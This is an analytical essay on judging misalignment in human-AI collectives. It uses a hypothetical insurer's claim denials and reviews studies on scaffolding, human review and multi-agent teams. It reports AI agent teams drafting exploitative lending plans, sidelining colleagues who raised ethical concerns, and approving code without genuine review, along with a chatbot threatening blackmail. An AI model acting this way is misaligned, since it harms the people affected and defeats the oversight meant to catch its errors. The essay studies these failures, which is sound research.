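# Where to Draw the Boundary of a Human–AI Collective When Judging Misalignment

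## What is being judged when people and AI systems act together?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, or in accordance with human values, and researchers call a failure to do so misalignment. The earliest writing to use the term "AI alignment" dealt with highly advanced machines that did not yet exist. The systems now in use mostly work as part of a group. People give them tasks, other software feeds them information, employees check what they produce, and firms decide what happens next. Anyone who calls a bad result from such a group misaligned has decided which members of the group they are judging. People often leave that decision unstated, and a different decision can lead to a different verdict.

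A hypothetical insurer shows why it is hard to say what is being judged. The company licenses a language model from a developer and uses it to recommend approving or denying each claim. A clerk reviews the recommendation and confirms or overrules it. Managers set how many files a clerk must close each day. An appeals office can reverse a denial if the claimant contests it. The claimants bear the result, which for some is a medical bill they cannot pay.

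Suppose the insurer denies a claim that its own policy covers. The developer's engineers will probably look at the recommendation. A regulator is more likely to look at the company, and may not much care whether the error began with a neural network or a clerk. Both can describe the denial accurately and still disagree about which system failed.

### Names for the parts

The *model* is the trained network alone. At the insurer, it turns the text of a claim into a recommendation, and it would be the same model if a rival company licensed it. The *scaffold* consists of the prompts, memory, tools and software through which the model acts. At the insurer, these include the written instruction to compare each claim with the policy, the search tool that fetches the claimant's earlier files, and the screen that shows the clerk the word "deny", with or without reasons. A *deployed system* is a model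 with its scaffold in a particular setting of use, including its oversight. At the insurer, it includes the clerk's review and the appeals office as well as the software.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express this distinction as B = f(M, S, C). B is the behaviour of the system in use, M is the model's weights (the values that training fixes), S is the scaffold, and C is the context, meaning who the users are, what the task is and how oversight works. They illustrate the formula with two medical systems built on an identical model. One passes a doctor's question straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other has a scaffold that makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems respond differently to a question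 about a drug interaction, but no test of M could reveal the difference because M is the same in both. An assessor also cannot grade the model and the scaffold separately and add the grades together. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave several leading models the same instruction to help users check their answers, the instruction raised one model to the top of the scale for such help and had no measurable effect on another.

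The managers' quota is harder to classify. It affects how long the clerk looks at each file, but nobody uses it to inspect a decision. Careful assessors could disagree about whether it is part of the oversight or part of the conditions under which the oversight takes place.

The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets a model to work and decides what it may do. Here the operator is the insurer, acting through its managers. The clerk uses the model but did not choose it and cannot rewrite its instructions. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses this role to separate whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals from what it does to everyone else.

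A *human–AI collective* is wider still and includes all the people, AI systems, organisations and tools that jointly produce an outcome, whether or not they share a goal. The model, the scaffold, the clerk, the managers and the appeals office all belong to it. Claimants are a doubtful case. They are mainly affected by the outcome, but they also help produce it by filing claims and deciding whether to appeal, since a denial stands if nobody contests it.

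Somebody therefore has to draw a *boundary* between what an assessor judges as the system and what the assessor treats as its surroundings. A *boundary judgment* is the decision, stated or not, about which parts, facts and interests count. If the insurer's auditors examine only the recommendations, they have made a boundary judgment that excludes the clerks, even if no one mentioned the clerks. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, follow safety-critical systems engineering in placing human agents, processes and supporting infrastructure inside the boundary. They also list how to determine an AI system's boundaries among the matters that developers and affected people have to work out together when they specify the system.

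The line between person and machine can shift after someone has drawn it, as the clerk's case shows. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in joint work, describes "epistemic drift", in which people gradually adopt the machine's criteria and lose some of their ability to assess its advice critically. A clerk who has confirmed recommendations for a year may have come to assess files much as the model does. An assessor who treats that clerk as an independent check outside the system would then be counting one judgment twice. The insurer would have to find out whether this drift has affected the clerk, for example by having the clerk decide some files without seeing the recommendation.

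The last element is the *reference standard*, meaning the goals, values or limits against which someone calls a system aligned or misaligned. For the insurer, it could be the text of the policy, the managers' budget, insurance law, or the interests of claimants. Researchers often leave it vague. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed papers on socially desirable AI behaviour from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research. Their annotators labelled each paper by the kind of behaviour it aimed at, and the most common label was "underspecified". The annotators read only titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may well be clearer in their full text. But a closer reading that followed also found papers that did not name the values or norms behind their judgments of desirability, or did not define the population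 concerned.

### What a charge of misalignment has to state

From here on, *misalignment* means a divergence between what a system pursues or does and a stated reference standard. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation between two things, so a speaker has to say what is to be aligned and to what. The speaker also has to say whether the comparison concerns goals or outcomes.

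A complete charge against the insurer would be, "Measured against the terms of the policy, the model and the clerk together are misaligned in their outcomes, because they deny claims that the policy covers." Without "the model and the clerk together", the fault might lie with the model alone, with a clerk who overruled good advice, or with the whole company, whose appeals office may since have reversed the denials. Without "measured against the terms of the policy", a manager who cares about the budget can reply that the same pair is performing very well. If "in their outcomes" and the clause explaining it are missing, listeners cannot tell what kind of failure to look for. The model may have learned to imitate past denials instead of applying the policy, which is a fault in what it pursues, or it may apply the policy faithfully to forms that claimants cannot fill in.

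Rival schools of research fill these blanks differently, and Jha and colleagues sort their answers into three ideals. Under the first, researchers compare behaviour they can measure locally with what developers intended, so they would test the insurer's model on sample claims. Under the second, they compare AI systems in realistic use with an outside moral or social standard, which would bring in what denials do to patients. Under the third, which concerns very advanced AI, they ask whether the ends a system optimises for include taking control from people. This ideal has little bearing on claims screening unless the model has some such end of its own. The three ideals differ in substance, because work that serves one can set back another. For instance, making a model more accurate reduces the harm it does by repeating falsehoods, but researchers who fear a capable and hostile system may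 object to the added competence.

The choice between goals and outcomes has caused particular trouble. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that some authors use "misaligned" for a deviation from a specified target, whether or not harm follows, and others for behaviour that turns out to be harmful. He argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, because an aligned system may do harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned one may do none. Intentions are an even harder standard to apply, since nobody can observe them directly and the word can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result the person would have endorsed. If the insurer's managers told the model to "flag doubtful claims" and the newspapers later report a scandal, the managers can sincerely call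 almost any part of it unintended. Großmann proposes fixing the target beforehand, drawing on negligence law, which judges conduct by what a person could have known at the time.

His objection counts against standards that people reconstruct after the event, but we can still judge outcomes. If the insurer commits in advance to paying every claim the policy covers, a wrongful denial shows that the company diverged from its standard, but not where the divergence arose or whether any part of the company was pursuing the wrong goal.

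### Cause, responsibility and misalignment

After a wrongful denial, people want to know what caused it, who is responsible, and what was misaligned, and they often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm in warfare with AI, reproduces a set of questions about responsibility, none of which mentions misalignment. They include which event caused another, who is answerable, who is liable, and whose duty it was to act.

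An outcome usually has several causes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adopts a test from legal theory on which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose that the model wrongly recommends denying a claim, the clerk confirms the denial, and the claimant does not appeal. Together these suffice to leave the bill unpaid, but if any one were missing, the other two would not. All three are therefore causes, even though the claimant is clearly not to blame. If the quota explains why the clerk confirmed the denial so quickly, it is a cause as well.

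On Porter and colleagues' account, someone is morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A clerk whose quota leaves no time to open the file may not meet the last two conditions. The clerk's job carries duties, but a duty should be achievable and should not conflict with the person's other tasks, and this insurer has asked for both careful checking and fast closing. Legal liability follows different rules. The law can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that vicarious responsibility does not require a causal contribution. This is compatible with Porter and colleagues' view that causation is necessary for liability, because the employee's act must still have caused the harm before the law passes the liability to the employer.

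The model can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, because no legal system recognises it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Even if the model was misaligned, that fact therefore never determines who must answer for the denial.

Misalignment can also occur without harm. Suppose the model gives weight to a claimant's postcode, which the policy does not mention, and a clerk overrules every recommendation this affects. No claimant is harmed, so nobody is liable, but the model still diverges from the policy. In another case, a hospital enters the wrong treatment code. The model applies the policy correctly to the file, the clerk agrees, and a patient with valid cover goes unpaid. The hospital may be responsible for the harm. Neither the model nor the clerk was misaligned with the instruction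 to apply the policy to the file, but the insurer as a whole fell short of its promise to pay every covered claim.

### A collective without one holder of its goals

When a single person acts, an assessor can try to find out what that person wanted and judge the act against it. The insurer's pattern of denials may not reflect what any one person wanted. Managers want costs to stay within the budget. The clerk wants to meet the quota and keep the job. The appeals office exists to correct errors, but it sees only the denials that claimants contest. The model has learned to reproduce the decisions in its training examples. Suppose the insurer retrains it each year on the decisions that were not overturned. A wrongful denial that nobody contested then enters the examples as a correct answer, the model recommends more like it, and busy clerks confirm them. After some years, the company may be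 turning away the claimants who are least able to appeal, though nobody there wanted this.

A collective does not always have a hierarchy with its goal at the top. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls it "vertical alignment" when the goals of subsystems sufficiently fit the goal of the system that contains them, but adds that not all entities sit above or below one another. Systems can also overlap without either having information about the other's goals. For example, the developer may have tuned the model to be suspicious of fraud across all its customers without the insurer's managers ever learning of it. Some groups do behave as though they had one goal, but an assessor has to show this for the particular group being judged.

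Judging each member separately is not enough. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", since aligned members can form a collective that does harm, and an aligned collective can still do harm when it interacts with other institutions. He concedes that the experiments he cites use different notions of alignment and that none shows that its members were perfectly aligned at the start. They support the weaker claim that safety training and shared objectives do not guarantee good behaviour from the group. Even on that weaker claim, an assessor cannot clear the insurer by clearing each of its parts.

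The insurer's contracts name their parties, but each covers a different group. The policy binds the insurer and the claimant, the licence binds the developer and the insurer, and the clerk's employment contract mentions neither the claimant nor the developer. Porter and colleagues note that contractual duties are owed between the contracting parties and only in very limited cases to anyone else. Each contract therefore records who owes what to whom, and none was written to list everything that produces a denial.

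One can measure misalignment within a group without attributing a goal to the group. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) scores the conflict among the weighted preferences of many human and AI agents in a given domain. The score also depends on which population the assessor chooses to observe. Surveying only the insurer's managers would probably reveal little conflict over denials, while including the claimants would reveal a good deal.

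## How can the verdict change when the boundary moves?

Two assessors can agree on every fact about the insurer and apply the same standard, yet reach opposite verdicts because one includes more of the insurer's parts within the boundary. Many tests of AI systems use a narrow boundary that includes only the model and a fixed set of questions. Such a test reveals less about a system in use the more the system's other parts change the result.

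### What a test of the model leaves open

Vishwarupe and colleagues treat this as a problem of identifiability. Evidence identifies a quantity if it leaves only one possible value. In their formula B = f(M, S, C), the behaviour B depends on the model M, the scaffold S and the context C. Knowing M alone leaves more than one possible value for B, as their two medical systems illustrate. Anyone who infers B from a test of M has either assumed a particular scaffold and context or assumed that they make no difference.

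The two medical systems are a thought experiment. One conceivable pair is enough to show that the inference is invalid, but it does not show how much real deployments of one model differ. If two insurers license the same model, give it similar instructions and employ similar clerks, a test at one may be a decent guide to the other.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also had two outside coders examine 16 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The coders read each benchmark's paper and documentation and scored it from 0 to 2 on eight features of interaction, such as whether it rewards a model for clarifying a vague request. They gave the same score in 120 of 128 cases, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). None of the benchmarks measures whether an answer helps the user check it. One earned partial credit for letting the user control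 how the model reaches its answer, and the other 15 earned none. A developer could therefore show the insurer excellent results on all 16 without measuring whether a clerk who reads the model's recommendations can spot the wrong ones.

Realistic data did not fill the gap. WildBench, one of the 16 benchmarks, draws its tasks from more than a million logged conversations but grades only a single response to each. The coders' agreement shows that two people can apply the audit's scheme consistently, but not that its eight features are the right ones, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a scheme from another research tradition would have produced a different audit. A missing measurement is also not evidence that deployed systems behave badly, but people who rely on these benchmarks would not find out if they did.

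Their experiment comes closer to the formula. They took three models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and changed only the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. One prompt was plain. The others told the model to ask for missing information, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its uncertainty and suggest ways of checking the answer. Each model answered 15 questions on medicine, law and technical matters under each prompt, which makes 180 transcripts. Twelve of the 15 questions left out something the model needed to know. Two raters then scored the transcripts without knowing which prompt lay behind them. These are the average scores, from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer on the 12 incomplete questions:

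| Model | Plain prompt | Ask for missing information | Plan and wait | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude received the maximum score in all 12 transcripts under the last prompt. Llama's average score was highest under the plain prompt and lower under the one that asked for help with checking, but with so few transcripts this could be chance. Across the three features the raters scored, the choice of prompt had statistically significant effects on Claude but not on the other two models.

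The study is small, with 12 transcripts behind each average, and it supports only a modest conclusion. The experimenters varied one piece of the scaffold and left memory, tools and the user's screen alone. They did not vary the context, and no users took part, so nobody checked anything. Claude also offered about as much help on the complete questions as on the incomplete ones (0.75 against 0.79), so its score may partly reflect a habit that users would not always want. Still, Claude's response to a few lines of instruction is a real example of the logical point. GPT-4o is an example of the opposite. Its average on this one feature was the same under all four prompts, so a test with the plain prompt would have predicted the other three. Testers cannot know beforehand which kind of model they have, so they have to test it in the scaffold that people will use.

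Larger experiments on safety had similar results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites Yin and colleagues, who tested agents on 750 tasks in physical or simulated surroundings and found that agent design affected safety more than the choice of model did. It also cites Rosser and Foerster, who searched automatically for safer arrangements of several agents and reported a 79.4% improvement.

Vishwarupe and colleagues go too far when they conclude that evidence from a narrow level provides "only an upper bound" for claims about any wider one. Read literally, this means that a deployed system can be no better aligned than its model, so an assessor could reject the insurer's whole process as soon as the model failed a test. Simple arithmetic shows why that would be a mistake.

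### The insurer's denials, counted four ways

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, all covered by its policy, and has committed in advance to wrongly denying at most 2% of them, or 200. (The figures in this example are invented.) An assessor who tests the model alone finds that it recommends denying 400, or 4%, so the model fails.

A second assessor includes a clerk inside the boundary. Given enough time to read the files, the clerk overturns 75% of the wrong recommendations, which corrects 300 claims and leaves 100 wrong. Together, the clerk and the AI have an error rate of 1%, which passes.

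Another assessor also includes the managers' quota, and so watches the clerk on an ordinary working day. Under the quota, the clerk overturns only 40 of the 400 wrong recommendations, or 10%, and 360 claimants go unpaid. The insurer now fails at 3.6%. If the assessor then includes the appeals office, which restores half of those claims, 180 remain unpaid and the insurer passes at 1.8%.

| Inside the boundary | Valid claims denied | Share of 10,000 | Verdict at a 2% limit |
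|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 | 4.0% | Fails |
| Model and careful clerk | 100 | 1.0% | Passes |
| Model, clerk and quota | 360 | 3.6% | Fails |
| Model, clerk, quota and appeals office | 180 | 1.8% | Passes |

In general, the number of wrongful denials is N × d × (1 − r) × (1 − a), where N is the number of valid claims, d is the share that the model wrongly recommends denying, r is the share of those recommendations that the clerk overturns, and a is the share of the remaining wrongly denied claims that appeals restore. With this model and no appeals, the insurer passes only if the clerk overturns at least half of the wrong recommendations. With the quota in force, it passes only if appeals restore at least 44% of the claims still wrongly denied after the clerk's review.

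Widening the boundary can therefore move the verdict in either direction. The appeals office can only reverse denials, so including it can only lower the count. The quota doesn't issue or reverse denials itself, but it raises the count by making the clerk worse at a job the assessor had already counted. To predict which way the verdict will move, an assessor has to find out how each added part affects the others.

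The four verdicts are consistent because each is about a different system. The insurer passes in the last row with the same model that failed in the first, which refutes the upper-bound rule if the rule is about outcomes, but the developer's model is still wrong about 400 people.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which favor the insurer. All the claims are valid, so the count ignores the opposite error of paying claims that the policy excludes, and an insurer that paid every claim would score perfectly.

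The clerk also sees every recommended denial. In practice, someone has to program the software to send files to the clerk. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. If only half of the wrong recommendations reached the careful clerk, the clerk would correct 150 of them and the pair would fail with 250.

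The result also depends on the clerk never denying a claim that the model was right to approve. There are 9,600 such claims, so a careful clerk who wrongly denied just over 1% of them would add about 100 denials to the 100 that remain, and the pair would exceed the limit.

The appeals figure is probably the most generous, because restoring half of all wrongful denials is much harder than restoring half of the contested ones. If only a third of the 360 claimants appealed, 240 would go unpaid even if every appeal succeeded, and the insurer would fail.

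The count treats all denials as equally bad. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) sets out a more demanding test. An assessor runs many simulations of how a model, or a person and a model together, makes decisions, and admits that way of making decisions only if the estimated probability of breaking a stated constraint stays under a threshold. The 2% limit is a threshold of this kind. Duffey adds another threshold, for the average loss in the worst cases. If the 180 people still unpaid at the end included everyone who needed an expensive operation, the insurer would meet the 2% limit but could well exceed the loss threshold. The count also leaves out delay, and whether to include it is a question about the standard. A claim that the appeals office restores after eight months is counted the same as one the insurer paid in a week.

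A simulation of American food-assistance payments has a similar structure. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), AI flags suspect payments and reviewers try to correct them. With the AI catching 80% of the errors it could detect, raising the reviewers' success rate from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met the error target from 17 to 21. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100%, with the reviewers held at 80%, also increased the number from 17 to 21. The results match because an error is corrected only if the AI catches it and the reviewer then fixes it, so the two rates multiply. When staff also reviewed cases that the AI had not flagged, between 24 and 27 jurisdictions met the target. All these rates are assumptions, as the clerk's are, so the simulation does not show how good reviewers really are.

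### Whether human reviewers correct the model

*Compensation* occurs when one part of a system corrects another part's errors, so that the whole meets a standard that the faulty part fails. The careful clerk compensates for the model, and the appeals office compensates for both. Companies and regulators rely heavily on compensation when they put a person "in the loop", so it matters whether a figure like 75% is realistic.

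*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

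Compensation is about what people add to AI, so only one of these comparisons is much use for judging the clerk. The gain of 0.64 measures what AI added to people, which would matter to a company deciding whether to buy the software. In the more useful comparison, the average hides two opposite results. Where people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

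An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both results with one design. Participants saw an item and the AI's prediction, then made their own decision. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the natural hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

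In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, much as the clerk does. When the task was to choose among fixed options, as the clerk's is, people working with AI did worse by an average of 0.27 than the better of the person or the AI alone. The insurer's model judges 96% of valid claims correctly. If clerks working without it would do worse, these experiments give the insurer little reason to expect them to correct the model's mistakes without adding their own.

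However, the evidence does not rule out the 75% figure. Most of these measures count errors in both directions, while the insurer's limit applies only to wrongful denials. A clerk who approved every doubtful file would save many valid claims from denial but also pay some that the policy excludes. This could make the process less accurate overall and still bring wrongful denials under the limit.

The AI in those experiments was mostly of an older kind that classified or predicted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI and found the same pattern. They used 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The combination tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts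 of the task. That gives the insurer some reason to assign its clerks separate work, such as phoning the hospital, instead of asking them for a second opinion on the same file.

The loss of 0.35 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results in the later review, those from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular office. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. It is reassuring that the figures closely match those of the earlier review, which people carried out by hand. However, the earlier review found no significant benefit from having the AI explain its advice, whereas the later one found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

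Two recent papers help explain why a good clerk might miss errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges who could consult an AI that they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that giving such judges useful help is far from simple. The clerk is in the same position, since 24 of every 25 valid claims arrive with the right recommendation. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) derives mathematically that a reviewer who overrates the drafter checks less and lets more errors through. In its experiment, when reviewers were told that the drafter's error rate was 3% but it was really 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When reviewers knew the true rate, they always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. The reviewers were evidently prompted language models, so these percentages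 don't show how often people would do the same.

Some studies use a looser standard for corrections than an insurer could. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) evaluates 280 runs of AI-assisted social science, with three experts rating each result. If the human in charge spots a flawed design and refuses to approve publication, the run counts as a contained failure and the system gets credit. This is reasonable for research, where an unpublished bad paper does little harm. A clerk who notices a problem with a file and sets it aside has also contained a failure, but the claimant still has not been paid, so for the insurer only the right decision compensates for the failure.

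The insurer could estimate its clerks' overturn rate by slipping in valid claims with deliberately wrong recommendations, on a normal day with the quota in force, and counting how many the clerks catch. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect natural ones, so the estimate would probably be too high. The paper's rule of thumb for dropping the review altogether is that an audit of about 3/q cases should find no errors, where q is the acceptable error rate. If q is 2%, that means auditing 150 cases.

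### Acceptable parts, unacceptable whole

The opposite of compensation is *composition failure*, in which every part meets the standard but the whole does not. This happens most simply when errors add up. Suppose the insurer's form-reading software garbles 120 of the 10,000 valid claims, which the insurer then denies, and a better model wrongly denies 150 of the rest. Each is well under the limit of 200, but together they produce 270 wrongful denials, so the insurer fails even with no clerk or quota involved.

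An assessor can predict that kind of failure by adding up the errors. The outcome is harder to predict when the parts behave differently together than they do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of agents built on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results concern Claude Opus 4.1, one of the company's older models.

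They used 12 tasks in which commercial success conflicted with doing right. In ten of them, a client asked a simulated consultancy for a business plan. The researchers modelled each of these on an enforcement action by an American federal agency. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and exchanged emails until one of them wrote the proposal. The other two tasks went to a software team, whose project manager divided the work among coding agents who had to approve one another's changes. This team built a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting false stories, and a policy for treating suspected sepsis in intensive care that could save money by missing cases.

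To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent in the consultancy the list of roles and told it to simulate the team's discussion before writing, so that it had the same cues as the team. They let the single coding agent take more steps because it had more to do. For the consultancy, seven AI graders scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on its business value and, separately, on how well it kept to the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The researchers call the second measure an ethics score but claim only that it measures adherence to those principles. They needed no graders for the software because they could run it on test data and count views, false articles, costs and missed cases of sepsis.

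On average, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy, the ethics gap was 2.92 points out of a possible six. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned the top ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. The graders might also have been rewarding cautious language, so the researchers asked human raters to judge 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38.

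In one task, a bank wants to increase its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable borrowers are often poorer households and minorities who pay late or refinance. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the single agent refused to help target these people and proposed a plan based on their financial health. The graders gave its response 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team given the same task proposed finding postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, selling loans there that encouraged refinancing, and keeping paperwork ready for the regulator. Its response scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

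Shen and colleagues found two causes in the transcripts. First, dividing the task narrowed what each agent thought about. An agent with a broad role would often raise an ethical concern, while one that had to search the web or project revenues did its piece of work and passed it on. Second, agents with narrow tasks ignored colleagues who raised concerns, then dropped those colleagues from later emails. A team can therefore carry on with a proposal after one member refuses, whereas no proposal gets written if a single agent working alone refuses.

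Review did not fix this. In the software team, reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the change without comparing it with their own work. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more false they appeared. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations and 20% of the single agent's. The task allowed less than 5%, so both systems failed, the team by much more. This looks more like a bug that nobody caught than an attempt to promote false news. The difference doesn't matter if the standard concerns outcomes, but an assessor would need better evidence to say that the team had the wrong goal.

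In the consultancy, the effect did not depend much on how the researchers arranged the team. The gap persisted across 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without. But the effect depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 in the news task, where single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount. The gap was largely absent from two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini worked so poorly in a team that it failed to format its emails.

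The evidence is also limited because the tasks come from two settings and deliberately set profit against principle. Each proposal had one human rater, a crowdworker, so nobody knows how far raters would have agreed. The researchers inferred the causes from reading transcripts. They did not test the division-of-labour explanation directly by removing that division and keeping everything else the same.

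Whether the parts were acceptable is also debatable. A team member and the single agent share a model, but the team member has a different prompt, a smaller task and teammates. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' formula, M is the same and S has changed. Nobody tested the web-search intern by itself and found it aligned in that role. The model more or less passed the test when it worked alone on the whole job, but that result did not carry over to the team. This supports the weaker form of Großmann's claim that alignment does not compose. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that a better model sometimes closes the gap between the single agent and the team, but an assessor would have to test the team to find out whether it has.

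Agents can also pull one another off course without any division of labour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of AI agents, typically 50, a choice between two opinions. At each step one agent, picked at random, saw what all the others supported and chose again. The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions and found that one formula described nearly all the choices:

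P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion, and m is that opinion's lead in the group, from −1 (nobody supports it) to 1 (everybody does). h is the model's own leaning, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, values chosen here for illustration, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support the second, it picks the first only about 8% of the time. A group that starts divided will settle on the opinion the model leans towards, but one that starts with a large majority the other way can stay there for a very long time.

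Both outcomes are possible if β is above 1 and the leaning, h, is weak enough. For β = 2, h must be between about -0.27 and 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed both outcomes for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's models, and about 30% did for the OpenAI model in the study. In one pair that did not, Gemma agents always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, however lopsided the start.

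The agents had no memory, no reasons to weigh and almost nothing in their prompt except a list of other agents' opinions, so they had little to go on besides the majority. A clerk or an AI reviewer with the claimant's file open has more to go on. De Marzo and colleagues also use "misaligned" in an unusual sense, for a group that settles on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start, whatever the merits of either opinion. A few of their opinion pairs have no moral content, such as pizza and pasta. Under this definition, a group whose model leans towards pizza is misaligned if it settles on pasta.

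## Is the operator part of the system or the standard it is judged by?

The company had committed to the 2% limit in advance, so the limit stayed fixed while the boundary around the insurer moved. An assessor can't rely on that commitment if the managers who made it no longer want to keep it. The managers' wishes can be the standard for judging the model or part of what the assessor judges, but they can't usefully be both, because a company judged only by its own wishes would pass whenever it got what it wanted.

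Suppose the managers tell the model to recommend denying valid claims from people who seldom appeal, and the model does so reliably. If the managers are outside the boundary, their wishes are the usual standard. The model meets that standard, so the denials count as misuse of an aligned tool. If the managers are inside, the standard must come from elsewhere, such as the policy, insurance law or the interests of claimants. The company and the model together fail by any of these standards.

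Some definitions leave this choice open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". Its example is a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and threaten them. Nobody intended that, so the chatbot's behavior is misaligned whichever group's intentions count. At the insurer, the managers intend the denials and the claimants do not, so an assessor has to choose between them before reaching a verdict.

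### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit name each choice. An AI system has *direct alignment* when its goals are consistent with its operator's goals, regardless of any externalities it imposes. By externality they mean an effect on people who did not agree to it and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. A system has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

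They illustrate the difference with Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. In one version, Mark discovers that the model is making users more politically polarised and carries on. This is a failure of social alignment, because the model did what he wanted at other people's expense. In the other, he is dismayed by the discovery. This is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. The model and the polarisation are the same in both versions, so even an assessor who keeps Mark outside the boundary has to find out what he wanted.

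Direct alignment can fail because operators misjudge their own goals, because they don't convey those goals to the system, or because the system translates them into the wrong actions. The insurer's model is directly aligned because none of these failures occurs. The managers know that they want valid claims denied, they tell the model so, and it complies.

Both definitions apply to an AI system, so an assessor can switch from the direct to the social standard without moving the boundary. The insurer's model is misaligned on its own by the social standard, because it pursues a goal that harms claimants. But the managers gave it that goal, and a verdict on the model alone would leave them out. A fuller verdict would be that the company and the model together are misaligned with claimants, because they aim to deny claims that the policy covers. Korinek and Balwit recognise this kind of case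 when they describe operators who break social norms as "themselves not socially aligned".

The social standard is harder to apply because people disagree. Korinek and Balwit begin with an ideal in which society has a complete ranking of the options and operates the system itself, so that social alignment is direct alignment with society as the operator. They then explain that nobody can expect to reach this ideal, citing Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no method of combining individual rankings, short of letting one person dictate, can be relied on to produce a complete and rational ranking for the group.

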